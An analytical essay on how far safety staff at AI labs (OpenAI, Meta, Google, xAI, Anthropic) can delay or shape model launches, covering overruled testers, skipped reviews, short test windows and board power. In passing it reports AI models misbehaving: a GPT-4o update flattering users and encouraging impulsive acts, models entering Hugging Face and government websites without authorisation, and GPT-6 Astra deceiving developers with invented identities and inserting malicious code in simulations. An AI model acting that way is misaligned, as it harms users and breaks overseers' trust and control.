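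OpenAI had little to lose by listening to the testers. It could have kept the previous version, which was working, while it investigated, and given up perhaps a few weeks of whatever extra use the more flattering model brought in. Instead it finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users had posted examples of the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is dangerous for users who are already unwell.

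Afterwards OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch.
- It would block launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and invite some users to try new versions early.
- It would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

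Seventeen months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two reasons, one of which was deception. OpenAI may have been applying the rule it adopted after GPT-4o, though this connection does not appear in any of the reports on GPT-6.1. If so, the testers it overruled in April 2025 eventually had more influence than they did at the time.

### Meta's companion chatbots

In early 2024, Meta released chatbots that users could treat as companions. Safety staff reportedly warned that these could hold romantic and sexual conversations, and objected to letting minors use them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected their recommendations, according to a filing by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who was suing the company over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters described the disagreement in January 2026, after a New Mexico court made the filing public.

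In internal messages from January 2024, the head of child safety policy argued against a product that let adults create romantic companions under 18. In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls to switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed.

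Meta said that Torrez had picked documents selectively. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not create under-age companions for romance. This fairly answers part of the charge. According to the messages, Zuckerberg agreed with staff about the worst cases but overruled them on parental controls and on how strict to be with everyone else. The filing contained no messages from Zuckerberg himself, so the evidence for his views is what subordinates and note-takers wrote at the time. Such records are still better evidence than recollections, and employees writing to each other had little reason to invent a decision by their chief executive.

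Acting on the objection would have required some engineering work and meant fewer teenage users for a product Meta was trying to establish. Meta later made most of these concessions. In October 2025, about nineteen months after the employee's complaint, it announced controls that would let parents turn off teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. In January 2026, days before the filing became public, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready. By then, reporters had published Meta's internal rules on what the chatbots could say to children, and the trial was weeks away.

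### Google's Bard and xAI's Grok

Google's launch of Bard, its first public chatbot, shows how an objection can lose force before it reaches the people who decide. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the launch because the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who directed the review group, removed the recommendation from the reviewers' report and made the risks look less severe. Gennai replied that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added more risks to the report. She also said that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether to proceed, since Bard was an experiment.

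According to Bloomberg, Gennai further explained that she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental release with more safeguards and a disclaimer. Google was under heavy pressure to answer ChatGPT, so waiting would have hurt its business. The decision is easier to defend than OpenAI's or Meta's. Bard made plenty of mistakes, but none caused enough harm to clearly prove the reviewers right. If Gennai's account is correct, the leaders were informed of the risks and made a judgement that reasonable people could share, but according to the reviewers, the leaders never saw the recommendation.

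The evidence about xAI is thinner. In early January 2026, users of its chatbot, Grok, were producing large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including minors, without their consent. CNN, citing anonymous sources, reported that staff had repeatedly raised concerns with Elon Musk about inappropriate content, and that in a meeting some weeks before the scandal he had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced their departures around the same time, but they did not give this as the reason.

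xAI's sister company, X, said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences, which puts the responsibility on users. In mid-January, with regulators in several countries investigating, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. CNN's account suggests that Musk personally decided how strict Grok should be, but it doesn't connect a particular warning to a particular launch. It therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the Meta documents do.

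### Comparing the cases

| Case | Effect on the launch | Who decided | Cost of heeding the concern | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two SSC requests | Delayed | SSC asked; company complied | Unknown | Sworn testimony |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Withheld | Not public | About 2.5 to 7 weeks of sales of a better model | Named official |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delayed and limited | Not public | Weeks of training time; extra monitoring | Company statements |
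| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted to partners | Not public; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the policy | General sales | Company statements |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o update, 2025 | None; withdrawn after launch | Not public | Small | Company's own admission |
| Meta: companion chatbots, 2024 | Little for teenagers until later | Zuckerberg, according to staff messages | Teenage users | Court filing |
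| Google: Bard, 2023 | Limited, experimental release | Senior leaders | Time lost to ChatGPT | Anonymous sources and Gennai's reply |
| xAI: Grok images, 2025–26 | None known before the scandal | Musk, according to anonymous sources | Use of a popular feature | Anonymous sources |

The form of the evidence explains these outcomes better than the harm a delay would have done to the company. OpenAI overruled its testers on GPT-4o even though a delay would have hurt it little, and gave way on GPT-6.1 even though a delay would have hurt it a lot. OpenAI's researchers in 2026 had test scores that had got worse, and OpenAI had promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The GPT-4o testers had neither. But the form of the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's staff described a specific risk in plain language and their objection still failed.

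A success rate calculated from these eight cases would be misleading. A lab has good reason to publicise an objection it heeded and to stay quiet about one it overruled, so overruled objections tend to come out only when something goes wrong or a court orders the release of documents. Outsiders rarely hear about warnings that managers rejected and that turned out to be mistaken. They also don't hear about fixes that testers request and get within a day, although these may be the most common way safety staff change a product.

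### Staff authority or outside pressure

OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful at the time of its August and September 2026 delays. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) placed the first delay among a run of alarming events, which included Stanford researchers using AI to create a synthetic virus. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. It announced the GPT-6.1 decision the following week, one day before its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting of AI executives.

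OpenAI plays down the connection between the Hugging Face incident and its August safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called them "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but conceded that the incident had made the work more urgent. Cynics say a lab withholds a model to make its technology sound powerful. Jackson doubts this, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models and OpenAI must have noticed. Lawsuits don't explain the Astra delays well either. Some of those against OpenAI concerned harm to minors, not hacking or deception, so lawsuits better explain Meta's change of course.

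OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the Hugging Face breach was already notorious, but withheld GPT-6.1 less than four weeks later. Jain explained the difference by saying that the newer model had done worse in testing, which only the people who ran the tests could have known. This suggests that safety staff had some influence, since outside pressure alone would probably have led OpenAI to treat similar models alike. The comparison is imperfect, because the September incidents had raised the pressure between the two decisions.

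On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and had put malicious code into public projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI kept selling it. Withdrawing a model that customers rely on costs far more than postponing one they have never used, so researchers may find it much easier to stop a launch than to reverse one.

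Anthropic worked in the same political climate, but in August it maintained in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. General alarm about AI therefore didn't force every lab to slow down. However, Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems only because somebody had mistakenly left the models' internet access on, so Anthropic had less to answer for than OpenAI.

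Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, gave Axios an explanation that combines the two. He said that OpenAI was making a real effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems; Josh Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If Freedman is right, safety staff influenced the August decision through the threat of quitting, which no framework mentions. That would be real authority, but it lasts only as long as they are hard to replace and rival labs want to hire them.

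Kolter's two delays are the best evidence for formal authority, since he testified about them two months before the breach became public, but they don't rule out outside pressure. If the committee made its requests after October 2025, OpenAI had just promised two state attorneys general that it would respect the committee's power, in return for permission to restructure, and would have been foolish to refuse. However, a legally backed power is supposed to create that kind of pressure, which doesn't depend on a scandal being in the news.

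A lab's reason for waiting matters little to the people a model might harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause and argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. The reason matters more for predicting the lab's next decision. Public alarm will probably fade between incidents, and a lab that waited mainly because of it could again launch models over its researchers' objections. OpenAI's commitment would be more credible if it withheld another model during a year with little public alarm.

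## Reviews that were skipped or cut short

Managers can launch a model that a safety team would object to without overruling the team. They can launch it before the team has seen it, or pick a date that leaves the team no time to act on what it finds. An outsider who counted only overruled objections would miss both cases.

Most of the public evidence about skipped reviews concerns the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft writes that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one is supposed to go to the DSB before its first release or its use in a further product. Microsoft says several frontier models, including GPT-4, have gone through this review.

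Reports often confuse two episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. In 2023, Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department saw no need for a DSB review of a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati has testified that this was untrue. GPT-4 Turbo may well have been reviewed, however.

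### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft began testing chatbots in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", according to a spokesperson's statement that Semafor published in February 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported the same month that a public test of Bing's chatbot, known as Sydney, was under way in November 2022. Users were already encountering the kind of behaviour that made it notorious after its wider launch in February, when Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns.

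Microsoft first denied that it had tested GPT-4 in India but later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026. The confirmation came in June 2024, when Microsoft told The New York Times that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model. Microsoft also said that the DSB had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them later.

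The late approval is hard to interpret. The DSB may have looked at the tests and found nothing wrong, or it may have seen little point in refusing a launch that had already happened. A refusal at that stage could not have prevented the launch and would mostly have embarrassed a colleague.

Accounts also differ on who was to blame. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, drawing on reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, holds Altman responsible for allowing the test and for not telling OpenAI's directors about the breach. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's staff could have warned Microsoft while their chief executive did not pursue the matter.

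Microsoft could go ahead because it had the model and ran the search engine. The DSB's rule worked only if a partner with its own product and deadlines chose to submit the model. Something similar seems to have happened with the wider launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. Bing's users had been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks when OpenAI released it under its own name on 14 March 2023.

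Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, raised the Indian test when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Mowshowitz takes a harsher view, arguing that the results of the test got into the text on which later models train, so that Sydney plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs. This is speculative. Most writing about Sydney dates from after February 2023, when far more people could use Bing's chatbot, so the Indian test can account for only a small part of any such effect.

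Campbell's argument holds even if the test did no damage. She could call the model low-risk with some confidence in 2026, after years of public use, but in November 2022 the DSB was supposed to find out whether it was. A company that skips the review whenever it expects a model to be harmless will also skip it when that expectation is wrong.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Murati described the other episode in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026. According to Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, and she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account differed from Altman's.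 As a precaution, she had the DSB review the model anyway.

Peters mentions one of OpenAI's GPT models without naming it. Hagey's reporting identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo and includes evidence from the time. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* reports that Altman made the claim about the lawyer in a Slack message, and that Murati later gave OpenAI's directors a screenshot of it. According to Mowshowitz, the company's head lawyer denied saying this.

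The message and the testimony are good evidence that Altman made the statement and that it was wrong. They are weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong, since he could have misremembered or misunderstood what a lawyer told him. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to criticise him. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing him. She would probably have left that out if she were trying to ruin him.

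It is less clear whether anyone skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. But he was responding to Molo's account and had no first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI did.

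Murati's testimony contradicts Molo, because she said she had sent the model through the DSB. But Mowshowitz writes of "the decision not to go through the safety board", which suggests that the review never took place. Altman may have decided against a review and Murati may have arranged one anyway. Murati's account deserves more weight than Molo's, since she was under oath and describing something she did herself. But the public doesn't know when the DSB saw the model, how long it had or what it concluded.

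Mowshowitz thinks that skipping a review would have been "not crazy" in this case. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper successor to a model that the DSB had already examined, and a company that fully reviewed every revision would release very little. He objects to the false claim about the lawyer. If the legal department had ruled that the model was exempt, Murati would have had no reason to pursue the matter. Altman's statement could therefore have ended the discussion before anyone weighed the risk, and it did not only because she asked Kwon.

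OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in the winter of 2022, when Altman told them that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's work. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Directors are even less likely to ask questions when they are told that a review has taken place than when they are told that it was unnecessary.

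Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, testified in court that the company's structure relied on its leaders to keep the directors informed, Piedmont Exedra reports. The directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Without reliable information, they couldn't know which models had gone through the DSB, so they couldn't enforce the rule.

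Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and he attributed the breakdown with the directors to misunderstandings. KTVU's account of his testimony includes no specific answer about the legal department. Zico Kolter, also on OpenAI's side, said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, well after both episodes.

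The trial didn't settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found for OpenAI because it found that Musk had sued too late. It didn't have to decide what Altman told Murati or whether the DSB had seen a particular model. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. The judge had reminded jurors that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts, and that applies to Molo's version of events.

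### Testing in days instead of months

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o's safety before first releasing it on 13 May 2024, eleven months before the flattering update that the company had to withdraw, but people dispute how much the review could achieve in the time available. The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* cites The Washington Post's finding that OpenAI squeezed the review into a single week. An anonymous employee said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Fortune (2024), also citing anonymous sources, says the review took nine days.

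OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. Another representative, whom the Post didn't name, acknowledged the one-week timetable and said that it was "just not the best way to do it". Both statements can be true if staff ran every planned test but rushed them. The claim about the timetable is fairly secure, because the company admitted it and its critics said the same.

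The party is weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies book venues in advance, and OpenAI's managers had reason to expect that GPT-4o would pass, since GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year. But once a company has invited guests, asking for another week of testing is a much bigger request, because the company would have to postpone the party as well as lose a week of sales.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch. According to its sources, staff had no time to double-check their results, and an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's own safety report, published that August, rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. A longer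 review might therefore have led to the same decision, but OpenAI would have known the model's persuasion risk before launching it.

By the following spring, short tests seemed to have become normal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its most powerful models, down from months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released later that April, had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model rather than the released one.

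OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The claim about efficiency is plausible, since a computer can put ten thousand dangerous requests to a model overnight, while a team of people might need weeks. But automation speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and the GPT-4 tester was talking about dangers that people noticed only after using the model for a long time.

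OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after it finished training in August 2022, but that didn't guarantee that the review came before people used the model. Microsoft's test in India fell in the middle of that period, so people there were getting answers from GPT-4 while OpenAI's testers were still at work.

### What testers can do in seven days

When time is short, testers can find a serious flaw too late for engineers to fix it before launch. Suppose that testing a model takes five days, and that engineers need another six to fix a serious flaw and test the model again. If the lab launches seven days after testing begins, it launches four days before the engineers could finish.

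The testers find the flaw at the end of day 5, two days before the launch and six days before a repaired model would be ready. They have done their job well and on time, but the lab must now either launch a model it knows is flawed or postpone by four days. The table gives the result for other launch dates.

| Days from start of testing to launch | Position on launch day | Delay needed for a repaired model |
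|---|---|---|
| 3 | Testing unfinished; flaw unknown | 8 days |
| 7 | Flaw known; repair unfinished | 4 days |
| 11 | One repair finished and retested | None, if the repair works |
| 17 | Time for a second repair | None, if either repair works |

Suppose each attempt to repair a flaw has a two-in-three chance of success. A lab that allows eleven days has time for one attempt, so it will have a sound model on launch day in 67% of the cases where testers find a flaw. Seventeen days allows two attempts. The chance that both fail is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the figure rises to 89%. Seven days leaves no time for a repair, so the figure is zero regardless of the engineers' skill.

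OpenAI's point about efficiency has some merit here. If automation cuts the test from five days to one, the test and the six-day repair fit into the seven-day timetable. A lab can shorten its reviews without making them worse if it doesn't cut the time for repairs. An outsider who hears only that testing fell from months to days can't tell whether the lab made testing more efficient or just gave its testers less time.

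Two days may also be enough for a cruder fix. If the model will help a novice break into a hospital's network, engineers can add a filter in a day to block such requests. They won't have time to test whether a user can get round it by calling the hospital a hotel. Short timetables therefore push a lab towards fixes that leave the model itself unchanged, even when its engineers know of better ones.

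### Outside testers in 2026

The newest evidence is about what outside testers are allowed to see, which affects how much they can do in a given time. A tester who can ask an engineer where the relevant records are may learn in ten minutes what would otherwise take a week.

When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November 2026, many safety researchers complained that the arrangement fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo Research, one of the assessors, described a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts the assessors, the company has to be included before they discuss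 anything substantive.

An employee with doubts about a launch may not want to share them with an outsider if the company knows about the conversation. That would be a serious loss. In April 2025, the people with doubts about the GPT-4o update had no test score to support them, so an outsider who read only test results wouldn't have learned of their concern.

OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI has published protocols for the programme that cover dispute resolution and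 discussions with employees. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, and few of its competitors' testers would get this much access.

Within three weeks, one of the four, Apollo, complained publicly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Apollo was testing whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether the safeguards would catch them. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo's complaint is more credible because it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access and so had good reason to keep quiet.

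Four months is much longer than the week some of o3's testers had, but the pilot doesn't delay any launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. At that pace, OpenAI could replace the model the assessors started with before they finish. Their findings may still be useful, because monitoring and safeguards carry over from one model to the next, but the findings will probably arrive too late to change any particular model's launch.

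*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include giving the company time to fix what they find before they publish it. This is normal practice in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. Repairing a flaw is a separate job from finding it and takes time, which is just as true before a launch. Yet the principle protects the company from bad publicity during the repair without requiring it to keep the flawed model off the market.

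### Who controls the date

Who sets the launch date can matter more than who holds a veto, because the date determines whether a lab's testers get seven days or seventeen.

Two hypothetical labs each launch ten models, three of which have a serious flaw that a five-day test would reveal. At Lab A, the safety team has a veto, but the product team sets the launch date and hands over each model three days before it. At Lab B, the safety team has no veto, but a fixed rule prevents any launch until eleven days after the testers get the final version.

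Lab A's safety team can block a release, but its tests are never finished by launch day. If it blocks only models it knows to be dangerous, it blocks none, and all three flawed models are released. Lab B's safety team can't block a release, but it finds all three flaws early enough for one repair attempt on each. If managers refuse one repair and the other two succeed, Lab B releases one flawed model, two fewer than Lab A.

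Lab A's team could control the launch date if it used its veto to refuse every model until testing was finished. But it would have to delay all ten launches, including seven of models with nothing seriously wrong, and each time it would have no evidence of danger to show a product team that had already announced the date. The team would need strong support from the lab's leadership to do this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has done something close to this on a smaller scale by asking for more data before its final review.

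Control of the date doesn't help if managers understand the problem and launch anyway, as Mark Zuckerberg reportedly did with Meta's companion chatbots. Lab B's rule also works only if the eleven days restart whenever engineers make an important change to the model. Otherwise the product team could submit an early version, wait out the period and launch a different one, which is why the Financial Times' report about testing earlier versions matters. And if the safety team could extend the eleven days as often as it liked, it would effectively have a veto, with the risks of over-caution that brings.

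The release date often depends on people outside the safety team and sometimes outside the lab. Google's conference seems to have set the date for GPT-4o, and Microsoft gave Bing users GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Outsiders can also push for a slower release. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer.

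A staggered release partly solves the seven-day problem. If the first ten customers get the model on day 7 and everyone else gets it on day 30, engineers can finish a six-day repair long before most people use it. The first ten customers still get the flawed version, as Bing's users in India did, so they should at least know they are taking part in a test.

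## Access to leadership, the board and job security

Safety staff who cannot veto a launch or control its date can still change it by persuading the person who decides. Their success depends partly on their evidence, but also on whom they report to, whether they attend the meetings where executives decide on launches, whether they can take a problem to the board, and whether they might lose their jobs for doing so.

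A long reporting line gives more people the chance to soften a warning before the chief executive hears it. If each manager passes on four warnings in five, 80% of warnings will get past one manager, but only 41% will get past four. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, since each manager may drop only what seems minor. At Google, according to the reviewers, a single person kept the recommendation against launching Bard from the leaders who approved it.

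The manager's other responsibilities also matter. Since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice president in charge of both research and safety. She can presumably order a change in training that a separate safety chief could only request, but she also has research goals to meet.

An evaluator who attends the launch meeting can respond to what other people propose. If a product manager suggests launching with a filter and fixing the model later, the evaluator can explain how easily users could bypass the filter. An evaluator who only sent a report may not hear about the filter until after the launch.

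California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives some safety staff a route to the board. Large developers must let employees who deal with catastrophic risks report them anonymously, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a lab launches a model seven days after testing begins, directors may not see a report until after the launch. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. It offers much less to employees worried about lesser harms, such as those from a chatbot that flatters its users.

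OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. He said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. He said the company later cited the memo as a major reason for dismissing him, along with a document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

### The board's failed attempt to remove Altman

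In November 2023 OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no investor had a vote. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed him, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that he would return. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, more business-minded directors replaced most of the old board. Of the four who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

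Altman had no formal right to overturn the decision. He won because the board needed the cooperation of people who supported him.

The employees had the most leverage, and many of them had money at stake. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Threatening to quit is usually risky because coworkers may not follow. Microsoft removed most of that risk by offering to hire OpenAI's staff at their existing pay.

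Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and had rights to use its technology. It had no seat on the board, but it could have continued much of the work by hiring OpenAI's staff. The directors would then have kept control of the nonprofit and its charter but had hardly anyone left to build the models.

The directors were also short of information. Toner later said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Their case against Altman relied heavily on a 52-page memo that Sutskever had compiled for the independent directors, much of it from material supplied by Mira Murati. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy protected the people who had supplied the evidence, but it also kept the directors from finding out how employees would react.

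### Whether a better explanation would have saved the board

Some people think the board had enough power but wasted it by explaining itself badly. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had never given them written evidence, despite many requests. Emmett Shear, whom the directors appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the process and communications had gone very badly and had damaged trust.

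Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that the directors felt unable to reveal that Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence. If so, the directors explained so little partly because executives lacked job security. If executives could have criticised Altman openly and kept their jobs, the directors would have been free to quote them.

Sutskever's behaviour counts against the idea that evidence alone would have been enough. He knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet by Monday he had signed the employees' letter. He said he regretted taking part in the board's actions and wanted to reunite the company. Even if employees had read his memo and believed it, they might still have preferred to keep their colleagues and the value of their shares. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist in May 2024 that a company's own governance cannot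 reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

An earlier and fuller explanation from the board would probably have reduced the number of signatures. The board didn't need to persuade everybody, because it would still have had a company to run if half the staff had stayed. But the explanation would have had to come before Microsoft's offer and before most employees had taken sides.

WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's dismissal, concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Tech Brew notes that the investigation didn't produce a full written report, so outsiders can't check the summary against one. Shear had also written that the directors did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

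The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether a board can stop a launch. Employees and investors lose much less when one model is held back for three weeks than when a popular chief executive is dismissed, and few people would resign over a delay. Zico Kolter testified that management did not resist his committee's two delays, which fits this view. If a chief executive refused to obey the committee, however, the directors would have to go to court or, like their predecessors, try to dismiss him. The current directors may also be less willing to do so. Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation describes a board filled with Altman's allies.

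### What OpenAI lost when it dissolved its safety teams

Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and co-led the Superalignment team, so the team had a direct route to the board for its first four months, until he left the board in November 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, as Jan Leike resigned over the company's priorities. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, and John Schulman, a cofounder, took over as scientific lead for alignment.

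Schulman left for Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left, and interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. Kokotajlo had left in April, so his count probably relied on what former colleagues told him. If his estimate was about right, much of the work could not have moved to other teams, because the people who did it had left the company.

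The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as humans. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams, with the economists going to the chief economist. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. He said he left for more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his research after he left.

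According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), OpenAI then dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after sixteen months, and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist". That account treats Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, which is doubtful because the newer team worked largely on explaining the company's mission to staff and the public. Counting the preparedness team, whose end is disputed, OpenAI had closed or reorganised at least three teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI in just over two years.

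OpenAI's reply that the work continues elsewhere has some merit. A separate safety team can become isolated, and an alignment researcher who sits with the engineers training a model may have more effect on it than one who sends them papers. Superalignment's research could move to other teams because it consisted largely of experiments they could run. The reply is less convincing for AGI Readiness. An economist who joins another team can go on studying jobs, but nobody on that team is responsible for telling the chief executive that the company isn't ready.

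Dissolving a team also eliminates its leader's position, even if every researcher keeps their job. Researchers who are moved to separate teams report to different managers, and each researcher may think that somebody else is raising a problem they all noticed.

### The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", violated its policies and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the three worked on the safety team and had allegedly given confidential information to an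 outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three shared or which organisation received it. The coverage reviewed in *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) contained no statement from the researchers. Most companies would dismiss people for passing on details of an unreleased model, particularly one that is good at hacking, but would be less likely to dismiss them for discussing a safety problem whose details could harm nobody. Both would count as sharing confidential information, so OpenAI's stated reason doesn't show which happened.

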